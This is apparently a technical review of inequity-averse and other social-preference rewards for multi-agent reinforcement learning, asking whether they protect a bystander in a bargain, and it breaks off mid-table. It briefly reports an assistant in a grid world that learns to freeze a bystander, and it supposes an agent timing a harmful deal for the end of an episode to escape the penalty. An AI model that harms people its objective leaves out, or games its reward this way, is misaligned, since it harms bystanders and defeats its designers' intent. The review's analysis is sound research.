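*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the dislike of being ahead as one of the first ways researchers found to get agents to cooperate in Cleanup. Several research groups have since used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for comparing new methods. A baseline can look weak if researchers put more effort into tuning their own method, so it matters how they chose the baseline's weights.

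Demir and colleagues searched for good weights and then tested the method in games where all agents have the same abilities and rewards. In a ten-agent Harvest, where the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine, inequity-averse agents did better than plain learners. The best weights were an $\alpha$ of 3 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, close to those Hughes and colleagues found.

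They also used Coins, a game with a red agent and a blue agent. Each agent gets 1 for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Inequity aversion worked better here than social value orientation, a method that penalizes an agent for departing from a target balance between its own reward and the others' average. The best $\alpha$ was only 0.05, and the best $\beta$ was 0.1. One likely reason for the low $\alpha$ is that an agent that falls behind can lower the other's reward only by taking its coins, which is the behaviour the designer wants to prevent.

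Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, got much less favourable results. Their paper carries a 2022 conference reference but appeared online in July 2026. They propose a reward that combines altruism with a preference for equality. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the future rewards of an agent and its partner, and both are positive, the agent maximises

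$$\left(wR_i^{\rho} + (1-w)R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $w$ is the weight on its own reward. With a $\rho$ of 1 this is just a weighted sum, and a lower $\rho$ makes inequality more costly. For example, Wei and colleagues used a $w$ of 0.3 and a $\rho$ of 0.2 in Cleanup. An agent with these values rates an equal split of 10 apples at 5, but keeping all 10 for itself at only 0.02. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt reward, this one never rises because another agent loses something.

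The experiments tested two agents at a time. In a hard version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows the results. Equality ranges from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where both get the same amount.

| What the agent learns from | Cleanup runs where both clean | Cleanup reward per step | Cleanup equality | Harvest reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
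| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and equality | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Inequity aversion made the outcome in Cleanup more equal but hardly increased the total. Wei and colleagues found that it worked mainly by getting the free rider to leave some apples for the cleaner, not by getting the pair to clean more. In the normal version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in 3 of 10 runs with inequity aversion and in 6 of 10 with the combined reward.

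The results for the average reward are also relevant to the reviewer's question about joint rewards. Agents given this reward earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse ones, but one did all the cleaning while the other ate nearly everything.

Wei and colleagues then varied altruism and the preference for equality separately. More altruism led the agents to clean more, although extreme altruism made the outcome very unequal. A stronger preference for equality made the agents share both the apples and the work more evenly, but had no significant effect on how much they cleaned. In Harvest, the preference for equality was less effective than altruism at keeping the agents from using up the apples, because two agents that eat everything quickly can still end up equal.

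The poor score for inequity aversion is only limited evidence against it. With two agents, there is no group for a single enforcer to police. The comparison in Harvest used only one random seed (one set of random starting conditions), so luck could explain some of the differences. Wei and colleagues describe how they searched for the weights in their own reward, but don't report the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the inequity-averse agents.

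*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports an even clearer failure in four-agent Cleanup, where inequity-averse agents did not learn effectively. It attributes this to their reliance on individual rewards in a game where the collective reward is essential. But two of the agents always started near the apples and the other two near the waste, and Hughes and colleagues had already identified such unequal opportunities as a difficulty.

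### Larger groups and stronger penalties

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, provide the most careful comparison. They tuned every method on a few random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight others. The table shows their results for Cleanup, including those for a benevolent reward, which adds a fraction of the others' average smoothed reward to the agent's own. Each cell gives the group's total reward per episode, followed by the poorest agent's total.

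| Number of agents | Plain learners | Inequity aversion | Benevolent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373, 48 | 820, 216 | 1,010, 0 |
| 5 | 248, 5 | 964, 96 | 1,530, 0 |
| 7 | 313, 5 | 345, 11 | 2,609, 0 |

With three or five agents, inequity aversion greatly increased both the total number of apples collected and the number the poorest agent received. The benevolent reward produced even more apples but always left at least one agent with nothing, because this reward can be high whenever the average is high, even if one agent does the cleaning and never eats. Inequity aversion made this division of labour less extreme but did not end it, since the two poorest of the five agents still did more than 70 percent of the cleaning.

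With seven agents, the inequity-averse group did no better than plain learners, given how much the results varied between runs. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they have not tested this. It also can't fully explain the result in Cleanup, where the selected agents had an $\alpha$ of 0 with both three and seven agents and so received no penalty for being behind.

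They offer another explanation for the method's problems in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner may soon have apples to eat. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating altogether, so tuning selected weak penalties, such as a $\beta$ of 0.03 with three or seven agents. This fits the earlier calculation that an agent may lose by eating an apple even when $\beta$ looks small.

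In a seven-agent Harvest with the original fines, inequity-averse agents ended with an average total of −1,935, compared with 211 for plain learners. Even a group that ate nothing would need about 38 fines per episode to lose that much. The 95 percent interval was plus or minus 4,576, so the average probably reflects severe fighting in some runs rather than a typical result. The original experiment's single enforcer could fine others without starting a feud, but when every agent dislikes being behind, a fine of 50 gives the target a strong reason to retaliate.

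The method can also repeatedly leave the same agents badly off. In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to every agent standing at it. Inequity-averse agents reached the highest possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Smoothed rewards restart with each episode, so an agent's gains from earlier episodes do not count against it. With ten agents, the total fell to 3.8 out of a possible 45.

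### Learning without seeing others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues also tried to remove the need for agents to see each other's rewards. In their version, an agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies what it has learned to the other agents' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. During training, the agents can still see each other's observations and actions.

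They also added a look-ahead, which counts the rewards another agent can expect from its current position, so a cleaner no longer appears far behind if apples are about to grow. With five agents in Cleanup, the total was 1,353 and the poorest agent got 252, compared with 964 and 96 when agents saw the true rewards but had no look-ahead. The agents also shared the cleaning almost equally. With seven agents, the total was 1,006 and the poorest got 100, so the method handled a larger group much better.

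These agents could see the whole map, however. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted them to a 15-by-15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the improved version earned nothing in Cleanup. The reward predictions were still accurate (their correlation with the true rewards was at least 0.98), so the look-ahead was the more likely cause. Removing it raised the total to 111. Agents that saw the true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it added to their reward. An agent with a limited view apparently misjudges how well off the others are about to be, and so gives up apples to reduce an inequality that does not exist.

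## Checking whether the shaped reward protects a bystander

Every agent in Cleanup and Harvest can act, but a bystander to a bargain may not be able to. Whether inequity aversion in two bargainers, A and B, protects a bystander, Z, depends on four things: whether the reward compares A with Z at all, whether the comparison includes Z's losses, whether Z is behind or ahead of A, and how much weight the reward gives a loss. Checking them in that order makes sense because the weight is irrelevant if Z isn't in the comparison.

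### Is the bystander in the sum?

Z counts in A's shaped reward only if the designer includes Z among the other $N-1$ players in the comparison. A programmer who treats shoppers or pedestrians as part of the environment leaves them out, perhaps without thinking about it. Z's weight is then zero, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Shaping the reward this way can be worse for Z than not shaping it at all. In Zhurakhovska's price-fixing game, where cooperation costs an outsider money, selfish players should defect, which spares the outsider. But two players with a $\beta$ above 0.5 who compare themselves only with each other can keep the cartel going, because cheating would put the cheater €10 ahead, which an inequity-averse player dislikes.

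*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) studies people whom an AI system's objective leaves out. In a small grid world, an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's choice of action affects where they end up a few steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

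One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
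| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

So with a weight of zero, how much harm the bystander suffers depends on whether harming them helps the assistant with something else. The goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. The other assistant had less reason to do so, probably because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was.

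The percentages may overstate the problem, since the definition counts even a tiny drop below the random assistant. The assistants also weren't inequity-averse, and nobody in the grid was bargaining. But the experiment shows that an assistant with a helpful objective can do a lot of damage to someone the objective leaves out.

### Does the harm show up as reward?

Suppose that Z is in the sum, but the environment never pays Z anything or takes anything away. Z's smoothed reward, the fading total that agents compare, then stays at zero. If A's smoothed reward $e_A$ is positive, the part of A's penalty that comes from Z is

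$$\frac{\beta}{N-1}\max(e_A - 0, 0) = \frac{\beta}{N-1}e_A.$$

This penalty is a tax on A's own income, so a deal that pays A $4 incurs the same tax whether Z loses nothing, $10 or $1,000. A will still choose that deal over a harmless one that pays $3, unless the total penalty uses up the whole gain. A designer who looked only at the code would see Z in the sum and might conclude that Z was safe.

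A smoothed reward of zero is not always a bad sign, though. In Yang and colleagues' grid world, people get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, so a trapped bystander also has a smoothed reward of zero. But freeing that bystander would let them earn rewards and so reduce the gap. We should therefore check whether a different action by A would have changed Z's smoothed reward.

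*LOPT* (2023), a paper on taxing learning agents, defines an externality as an effect on others that an agent's own reward does not reflect. Inequity aversion can make A's reward reflect such an effect, but only if Z's reward already does. For example, if Z's reward measures only money, A's reward will not reflect pollution that makes Z ill.

Estimating Z's reward instead of reading it from the environment may not solve this problem. Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate others' rewards by predicting what they themselves would have received in the same position. This works if everyone's rewards follow the same rules and the judging agent has experienced something like the other agent's situation. A factory agent that has never lived downstream of a factory hasn't experienced the harm its waste does to those who do, so it might well predict that they lose nothing.

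The method in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) could hide Z's losses even when the environment records them. Each agent trains a neural network to predict its next observation from all agents' actions. It then removes one agent from the calculation and measures how much the prediction changes. This gives the removed agent's environmental impact $d$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The shaped reward multiplies the other agent's smoothed reward by $d$ before comparing it with A's.

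The method is meant to make agents take more responsibility for those who have less influence. It does so if the other agent's smoothed reward is positive. If A has 4 and Z has 3, the gap is 1 when $d$ is 1 and 4 when $d$ is 0. But if Z has lost money and is at −10, the gap is 14 when $d$ is 1 and only 4 when $d$ is 0. A bystander who cannot act would presumably have a $d$ close to zero, so the method would again only tax A's income.

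This flaw would not have been obvious in the experiments, because every agent in them could act and collect apples. In Cleanup, agents using the method earned a total of 663, compared with 432 for ordinary inequity-averse agents and 484 for plain learners. In Harvest, agents using the method earned 686, inequity-averse agents 495 and plain learners 622. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi didn't tune the inequity-averse agents, which may explain why those agents did worse than plain learners in both games.

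### Is the bystander behind or ahead?

If the reward does register Z's losses, their effect on A depends on whether Z is richer or poorer than A. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes out the Fehr–Schmidt formula for a decision maker and a passive person. The passive person's payoff has a positive weight if they are poorer than the decision maker and a negative weight if they are richer. With the $\alpha$ of 5 and $\beta$ of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the negative weight is 100 times as large as the positive one, so an agent gains far more reward when a richer bystander loses than it gives up when a poorer one loses the same amount.

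Hughes and colleagues also ran three small games that show both effects. Two players collect apples in separate rooms, and only one has a button, which is the only way either player can affect the other.

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What the button does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Left player | Moves all uneaten apples to the right room |
| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | Left player | Adds apples to the right room |
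| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | Right player | Destroys the left player's uneaten apples |

A selfish player has no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the plain learners behaved accordingly. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed it significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples. In Dictate apples, this could only reduce how many apples they ate. Agents that disliked being behind pressed the button in Take apples, which destroyed the richer player's apples without gaining them any.

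These games are the closest evidence on how inequity-averse agents treat someone who cannot respond. The generosity in Dictate apples is encouraging because the agents gave up reward to be generous. However, the player without a button was the only other player, so the agent had no partner to satisfy, and the whole penalty depended on the gap between their two rewards. The agents also never had a chance to profit by harming the other player. The games therefore don't show whether an agent that dislikes being ahead would turn down a profitable deal to spare a bystander.

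Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The behaviour in Take apples fits this definition when the other player is ahead. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that spite can make conflict worse because a spiteful agent is less averse to conflicts that destroy resources on both sides. Likewise, an agent with a high $\alpha$ has less reason to avoid a breakdown in talks that would hurt a richer bystander.

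It can also be hard to tell who is ahead. Demir and colleagues give an example in which two prisoners face the same dilemma, but one has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the exploited cooperator gets three, so comparing their sentences directly makes the defector look like the victim.

One test used a ten-agent Harvest in which five agents got 0.5 per apple and the other five got 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the other shaping method tested, the low-reward agents appeared to fire specifically at the high-reward ones. Hitting them narrowed the gap whether or not they had been taking too many apples. A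 bystander who earns more than the bargainers could become a target for the same reason.

Demir and colleagues' solution is to measure each agent's smoothed reward relative to the lowest and highest values that it has had so far:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}.$$

This made both types of agent cooperate more in Harvest, but it could be bad for a bystander. Suppose Z's smoothed reward starts at zero. Whether Z then loses $10 or ten cents, its value falls to the bottom of its range, so $\hat{e}_Z$ is 0. The adjustment therefore removes the difference between a serious harm and a trivial one, along with the misleading differences between roles.

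Another problem is that smoothed rewards measure recent income, not wealth. A rich bystander looks poor after earning nothing for a while, and a recent payment may make a poor one look rich. In the earlier deal where everyone starts with $10, that money counts only if the environment pays it as a reward, and even then its effect fades over time.

### How large is the weight?

Suppose now that Z is in the sum, Z's losses count as reward, and A is ahead of Z. An action by A costs Z an amount $h$ at a single step. Z's smoothed reward is lower by $h$ at that step, by $\gamma\lambda h$ at the next step and by $(\gamma\lambda)^2h$ at the one after. A's penalty rises each time by $\beta/(N-1)$ times this amount. A also discounts a penalty $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, so the loss reduces A's total discounted reward by

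$$\frac{\beta h}{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(\gamma\lambda)^k = \frac{\beta}{(N-1)(1-\gamma^2\lambda)}\,h,$$

as long as Z stays behind. The discount factor appears twice because it is part of the smoothing and also part of how A values the future.

The weight on each dollar of Z's loss is $W$. With illustrative values of $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.975$, the repeated penalties multiply $\beta$ by about 22.5, so $W$ is 0.56 with three agents and 0.28 with five.

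If everyone starts equal, the earlier deal, which pays A and B $4 each and costs Z $10, leaves A $14 ahead of Z and level with B. In a one-shot game with a $\beta$ of 0.05, A would lose only 35 cents of utility from this gap and would accept. With smoothing and three agents, the total penalty is $14 \times 0.563$, or about 7.88, which is more than the $4 gain, so A refuses.

With five agents, whether A accepts the deal depends on how the other two do. If they also gain $4 each, the penalty is $14 \times 0.2815$, or about 3.94, and A accepts for a net gain of 6 cents. If they gain nothing, A would also be $4 ahead of each of them, so the penalty rises to about 6.19 and A refuses. The deal would cost Z $10 in both cases, but Z is protected in the second because the deal leaves the other two unaffected.

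More generally, if A and the other bargainers each gain $g$, A accepts when

$$h < \frac{g(1-W)}{W}.$$

The table shows this limit for the illustrative values and for the weights that Demir and colleagues selected for Coins and Harvest, with a $\lambda$ of 0.9. In both games, "Z" stands for another agent that the action harms. The limit for Harvest assumes that the other eight agents gain as much as A.

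| Setting | β | Agents | Weight W | Largest loss A accepts per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, three agents | 0.05 | 3 | 0.56 | $0.78 |
| Illustrative, five agents | 0.05 | 5 | 0.28 | $2.55 |
| Coins | 0.1 | 2 | 0.85 | $0.18 |
| Harvest | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | $20.22 |

The same $\beta$ of 0.05 thus makes an agent very protective in one setting and nearly indifferent in another. A designer who copies the value from a published experiment without copying $\lambda$ and the number of agents has little idea how much protection it gives. The protection also depends on whether agents compare smoothed rewards or rewards from a single timestep. Wei and colleagues say their inequity-averse agents compared rewards at the previous timestep. If this means they used no smoothing, a single loss counted only once, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would give a weight of about 0.025 with three agents.

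Coins offers a rough check on the formula. An agent gains 1 from taking either coin, but taking the other agent's coin also makes that agent lose 2. If the agents start level, taking its own coin therefore puts an agent 1 ahead, and taking the other's puts it 3 ahead. The agent should learn to take only its own coins if $W$ is below 1 but $3W$ is above 1, which requires a $\beta$ between about 0.04 and 0.12. The $\beta$ of 0.1 that Demir and colleagues found by trial and error is in this range. The range is wide, so this is only mild support, and the calculation leaves out the small penalty for being behind.

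A large weight also has drawbacks. With the illustrative values and three agents, A turns down a deal that pays A and B $4 each and costs Z $4, although the deal raises the total by $4. If A gains $1 and nobody else gains anything, the penalties add up to $1.13, so A would refuse the dollar even though taking it harms no one.

The weight is also smaller near the end of an episode, because fewer steps remain in which to penalise the agent. With three agents, the deal that costs Z $10 becomes worthwhile for A when 15 or fewer steps remain, counting the step on which A makes it. At the last step, the penalty is only 35 cents, as in the one-shot game. An agent that can tell how many steps are left could therefore learn to avoid the harmful deal for most of the episode and make it just before the end.

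Keeping a record between episodes might prevent this. Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents a "standing ledger" of everyone's estimated earnings, which makes further gains worth less to an agent that has been ahead in the past. In Escape Room, where the same agents had always given up reward to open the door, the ledger led the group to share that loss. A ledger that included Z could in principle make a harm late in one episode count in the next. But it would have to record Z's losses accurately, which depends on whether they show up as reward.

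### What a direct test would look like

There appears to be no published experiment in which inequity-averse learning agents bargain over a deal that affects a party who can neither act nor veto it. Two recent studies include some of the parts such an experiment would need.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with AI systems that advise them, coach them or trade for them. Each trade between two players changes which trades are possible for the third. The third player is a bystander only temporarily, because everyone gets a turn. An experimenter could adapt the game by taking away the third player's turns and replacing the other two players with learning agents.

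Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained two agents that took turns choosing between a safe payment and a lottery for both of them. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payment, the chooser lost reward equal to the shortfall times a weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 1.118 increased the share of safe choices from 10 to 46 percent and reduced the average difference between the two agents' returns from 2.55 to 1.55.

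The partner could not affect the choice, so a direct penalty for someone else's loss can change how an agent treats a passive party. But the partner got to choose in the next round, and the two never bargained. The penalty also didn't depend on which agent was ahead, so the result is weak evidence about inequity aversion. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. They based the weight of 1.118 on people's happiness ratings, in which the effect was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.44$).

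A direct test could use the deal from the earlier examples. At the start of each episode, A and B receive $10 each and Z receives either $10 or $30. A can then propose a deal, which takes effect if B accepts. The episode continues for another 200 steps so that the penalties can build up. Z loses $10 in both the harmful deal and the spiteful deal, but A and B gain $4 each in the harmful deal and pay $1 each in the spiteful one.

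The experimenter would train separate groups of agents, each with a different reward. The table shows what the formulas predict, using the illustrative values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, a $\beta$ of 0.05 for agents that dislike being ahead, and an $\alpha$ of 5 for those that dislike being behind. In the last row, each agent's reward includes half of Z's gain or loss.

| What A and B learn from | Harmful deal, Z has $10 | Harmful deal, Z has $30 | Spiteful deal, Z has $30 |
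|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Dislike of being ahead, Z not in the sum | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Dislike of being ahead, Z in the sum but always at zero | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Dislike of being ahead, Z in the sum | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Dislike of being behind, Z in the sum | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Own money plus half of Z's | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

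Varying Z's starting money separates concern for Z from concern about inequality. If agents that dislike being ahead spare Z only when Z has $10, they are protecting equality rather than Z. Only the explicit term predicts that A and B will refuse to harm Z regardless of Z's wealth.

Timing should matter as well. If A and B make the harmful deal 40 steps after the starting payments, Z's lead of $20 will have faded to about $4.90. The deal then puts A about $9.10 ahead, and A incurs a penalty of about 5.15. An agent that dislikes being ahead should therefore refuse to take $10 from the richer bystander, although it would have accepted at the start. This prediction would be useful to test because it is specific to smoothed rewards and the behaviour would be strange in a person.

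The experimenter should choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a version of the game without Z and then leave them unchanged. Otherwise, the search for good weights might select those that happen to protect Z, and the result would not show what an ordinary designer could expect. The experimenter should also report Z's payoff separately, since the group's total can rise while Z loses. Each condition needs many random seeds, because results varied a lot between runs in several of the earlier experiments.

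The main reason to run the experiment is that the agents may not behave as the arithmetic predicts. Suppose Z loses the $10 only 50 steps after the deal, as when pollution takes time to cause damage. Discounting then reduces the weight on the loss from 0.56 to about 0.34. If Z started with $10, A should still refuse, since the penalties total about 5.66 and the gain is $4. But in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, delaying the inequity penalty removed its benefit. A learning agent might therefore accept the deal and never learn that it caused the later drop in reward.

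## Adding an explicit term for third parties

Inequity aversion protects a bystander only if harming them widens a gap that the agent dislikes. A designer who doesn't want to rely on this can add an explicit third-party term, which makes the agent's reward depend directly on the bystander's welfare.

### Weighting the bystander's payoff

The simplest version adds Z's payoff to A's own, multiplied by a weight $\omega$:

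$$U_A = x_A + \omega x_Z.$$

With an $\omega$ of 0.5, A treats a loss of $1 to Z like a loss of 50 cents to itself. The deal that pays A and B $4 each and costs Z $10 changes A's utility by $4 - 10\omega$, so A refuses if $\omega$ is above 0.4. B's calculation is the same. Z's wealth and the number of other agents make no difference, although both mattered a great deal under inequity aversion.

If A and B each gain $g$ and Z loses $h$, A accepts when $h < g/\omega$. The deal lowers the total when $h > 2g$, so an $\omega$ of 0.5 blocks exactly the deals that lower the total. An $\omega$ of 1, which gives Z the same weight as oneself, also blocks some deals that raise the total, such as one that pays A and B $4 each and costs Z $6. This weight is too high because each bargainer counts all of Z's loss but only half of the joint gain. With $m$ bargainers who gain equally and must all agree, the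 corresponding weight is $1/m$.

If the gains are unequal, a party with an $\omega$ of 0.5 may refuse a deal that raises the total. For example, if A gains $7, B gains $1 and Z loses $6, the total rises by $2, but B refuses. Both A and B would accept if they split the $8 evenly. If A and B can divide their gains freely, an $\omega$ of 0.5 lets them find an acceptable split whenever their joint gain is larger than Z's loss.

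With a weight below 1, however, A still gives Z nothing when it divides $10, because each dollar for Z costs A $1 and is worth only $\omega$ to A.

A learning agent would receive $\omega$ times Z's reward at each step, and would discount Z's later losses as it discounts its own. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a $10 loss that arrives 50 steps after the deal counts as about $6.05. An $\omega$ of 0.5 then gives a penalty of about $3.03, which is less than the $4 A gains, so A accepts the deal. With this discounting, A rejects the deal only if $\omega$ is above 0.66.

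### Other terms

Instead of weighting Z's payoff separately, A could maximise the total payoff of everyone affected:

$$U_A = \sum_j x_j.$$

A then refuses every deal that lowers the total, however the bargainers split the gains. But A no longer cares which of them gets the money, so it would accept an offer of nothing in an ultimatum game.

A could also maximise the payoff of the worst-off person,

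$$U_A = \min_j x_j,$$

which protects Z strongly while Z is the poorest and not at all once Z is comfortably ahead. Charness and Rabin's formula mixes these two concerns with the agent's own payoff.

Another option is social value orientation, the target-balance method that Demir and colleagues compared with inequity aversion. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the balance as an angle. If $\bar{x}_{-A}$ is the average payoff of the others, the angle and A's utility are

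$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{x}_{-A}}{x_A}\right), \qquad U_A = x_A - w\left|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\right|.$$

The angle is 0° if A gets everything, 45° if A gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if A gets nothing. The weight $w$ sets how much A minds missing its target.

A designer could instead penalize A for harming Z, so that $U_A = x_A - c_A$, where $c_A$ is A's share of Z's loss. Penalizing each bargainer by half of the loss blocks the same harmful deals as an $\omega$ of 0.5, but gives neither of them a reason to help Z.

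Finally, the designer could limit the harm rather than put a price on it. If Z starts with $x_Z^0$ and the limit is $L$, A solves

$$\max x_A \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_Z \geq x_Z^0 - L.$$

The table applies these terms to four deals. Everyone starts with $10 unless stated otherwise, and A and B each gain $4 in the first three. The row for social value orientation uses a target of 45° and an illustrative $w$ of 15, with angles in radians.

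| Term in A's reward | Z loses $10 | Z loses $6 | Z has $30, loses $10 | A and B gain $40 each, Z loses $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0.5, or a charge of half the harm | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| ω = 1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Total payoff | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Payoff of the worst-off | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Social value orientation | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
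| Harm limit of $5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Social value orientation is the weakest of these as protection for a bystander. It permits the harm to a rich Z because the deal brings A closer to its target. It also uses the others' average, so A's penalty is the same whether B and Z have $7 each or B has $14 and Z has nothing. The penalty doesn't grow with the stakes either, because the angle depends only on the ratio of payoffs. Final payoffs of $14, $14 and nothing incur the same penalty as $50, $50 and nothing.

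The main choice is whether to put a weight or a limit on Z's losses. With a weight, a large enough gain to the bargainers justifies any harm to Z. A limit prevents this, but it also blocks the last deal in the table, where the bargainers gain $80 and Z loses $10. Below the limit, A would accept a deal that costs Z $4.99 in order to gain one cent. A limit on each deal also does little to stop losses from adding up over many small deals, so the designer would need to count Z's losses across all of them.

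### Charging for harm when agents report their own losses

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys ways to make learning agents pay for harm to others. One is a Pigouvian tax, which charges agents for each unit of harm. It requires a central authority that knows roughly what the harm costs and can collect the tax. Another is to cap the total harm by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits, each of which allows one unit. Agents that gain the most from each unit of harm can then outbid the rest. The authority doesn't have to set the price, but it must still choose the cap.

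Ng and colleagues base their own proposal on a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which asks all the agents how much they value each possible joint action. The mechanism picks the action $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first term is the best the others could have done if agent $i$'s wishes didn't count, and the second is what they actually get. In the basic one-shot version, each agent's best strategy is to report its true values. This helps protect bystanders, since A and B would otherwise have a reason to overstate their gains, and Z to overstate the harm.

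Suppose the deal costs Z $5. The total rises by $3, so the mechanism approves the deal. Without A, the best choice for B and Z would have been no deal, because B gains $4 and Z loses $5. A therefore pays the $1 difference, and B pays $1 for the same reason. These payments go to the mechanism, so Z still loses $5.

The result is stranger when the deal costs Z $10. The mechanism correctly rejects the deal, but Z has to pay the $8 that A and B could have gained together if Z's wishes didn't count. Z therefore pays $8 to avoid a $10 loss. Ng and colleagues point out the same problem in a sale, where the seller has to pay to keep a good they already own. The usual guarantee that nobody loses by taking part assumes that every value is non-negative, but a deal has negative value for anyone it would harm.

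One of their solutions is to require that nobody pays when there is no trade. Here, that means Z pays nothing when the mechanism rejects the deal. If the deal costs Z $5, A and B still pay $1 each, but Z now receives $8, and all three end up $3 better off. But someone has to supply the other $6. Z also has to be able to report a value. If Z reports nothing, the mechanism approves the deal that costs Z $10 and charges A and B nothing.

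### Agents that consider what others can do next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, studied explicit terms in small grid worlds. In their main version, the agent finishes its task and leaves the world in some final state $s'$. At that point it receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\omega \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a guess about how much future reward others can get from a given state, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. Harm that appears only after the agent has finished therefore still affects the agent's reward. Alamdari and colleagues call the weight a "caring coefficient".

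One experiment used a version in which two agents act at the same time and the first receives $\omega$ times the second's reward at every step. Each agent has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in a factory and leave. The second agent follows a fixed routine. The table shows the rewards, which are negative because each agent loses 1 for every step.

| ω | First agent | Second agent | Total |
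|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent puts almost no weight $\omega$ on the second, it leaves with the key and the second can't finish. Returning the key would leave the first agent 1 worse off and the second 90 better off, so a weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough for the first agent to return it. When $\omega$ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 worse off and the second 8 better off.

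This clearly shows that a tiny weight can prevent serious harm when avoiding it requires little sacrifice. It is weak evidence about bargaining, where avoiding the harm means giving up the whole profit. Preventing the harm in the earlier example would take a weight about 36 times as large.

Alamdari and colleagues also compared three ways of counting other people's welfare. In their example, an agent plays with a doll and decides where to leave it for the others, who start in different places. An agent that maximises their average welfare leaves the doll near most of them, while one that maximises the lowest welfare leaves it closer to whoever is furthest away. The third method penalises the agent for making anyone worse off than at the start, but doesn't reward it for improvements. That agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would hurt one of the others. This method resembles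 a term that penalises A for harming Z, and would suit a designer who wants A to leave Z alone rather than manage Z's affairs.

### Free-riding on a shared reward

Agents that all care about the group can still divide the work and the rewards very unevenly. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with social value orientation. Groups of five drawn from these populations played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Either all the agents had the same target or their targets varied around an average. The equality measure again ranges from 0 to 1.

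| Agents' targets | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
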